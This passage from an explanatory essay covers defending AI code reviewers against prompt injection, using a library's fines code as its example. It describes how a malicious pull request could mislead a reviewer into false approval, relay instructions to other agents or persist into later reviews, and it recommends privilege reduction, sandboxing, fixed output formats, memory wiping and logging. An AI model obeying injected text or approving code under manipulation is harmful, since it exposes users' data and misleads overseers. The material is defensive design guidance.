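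The library could add a rule that the fines code must not use the network, and either prove this or have the operating system enforce it. But it can only add rules for dangers somebody has thought of. Zietsman lists several kinds of defect that are hard to specify in advance. Some depend on the running system, such as slow responses or a network that partly fails. Others concern the structure of the code, such as when half the program follows an old design and half a new one. The specification may also be wrong. If the librarians forget to mention that they don't charge for days when the library is closed, a proof will confirm that the program charges for those days.

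Zietsman would use AI reviewers mainly for the structural problems that tests and automatic rules don't catch. They could also look for dangers that the specification leaves out, such as the code that sends addresses to a stranger. For these problems the library would again depend on the reviewer's judgement, so it should limit what a misled reviewer can do.

### Limiting the damage from a misled reviewer

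David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre describes language models as "inherently confusable" and doubts that prompt injection can ever be fully eliminated. He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to be wary of products that claim to stop them. Filters that block known phrases are a weak defence because an attacker can reword the text in endless ways. He prefers safeguards that don't use a language model and restrict what the system can do, whatever it has read.

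He recommends a rule from a public discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who submits a change to the library's fines code can read the public files and post comments, but can't see passwords, close other people's tickets or approve the change. The AI reviewer couldn't do those things either. Its approval wouldn't count towards merging, although its objections could still alert a person. The reviewer would also lose access to private documents that might help it understand the change.

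Removing the reviewer's credentials doesn't make it safe to run the submitted code, which may be malicious whatever the reviewer's verdict. The library should run the tests on a temporary, isolated machine with no passwords or network connection, then delete the machine. If the reviewer needs an outside package, another program can fetch it beforehand, provided the package is on an approved list.

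A fixed output format limits what the reviewer can pass on. The library could accept only a verdict, a file name, a line number, a defect type from a fixed list and an input that triggers the defect. An ordinary program would discard anything else, then run the code on that input in isolation to see whether the defect is real. This would stop a manipulated review from carrying instructions to another agent, but it would also make the reviewer less useful, because some design problems take a paragraph to explain. The library could show such explanations to people but not to other agents.

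To stop a manipulation from carrying over to later reviews, the library should also delete the reviewer's memory after each change and ignore any edits the pull request makes to the project's instruction file.

David C also recommends logging what the model reads, writes and does. Attackers usually need several attempts to refine their methods, so repeated failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. This won't catch an attacker who has practised on a separate copy of the reviewer.

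These limits can protect the library's passwords, its other tickets and its future reviews, but they don't make a false approval less likely, because even the strictest format allows the word "approve". David C suggests that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. For such code, like the part of the library's system that stores borrowers' addresses, approval would have to come from a person or from evidence that a separate program can check.
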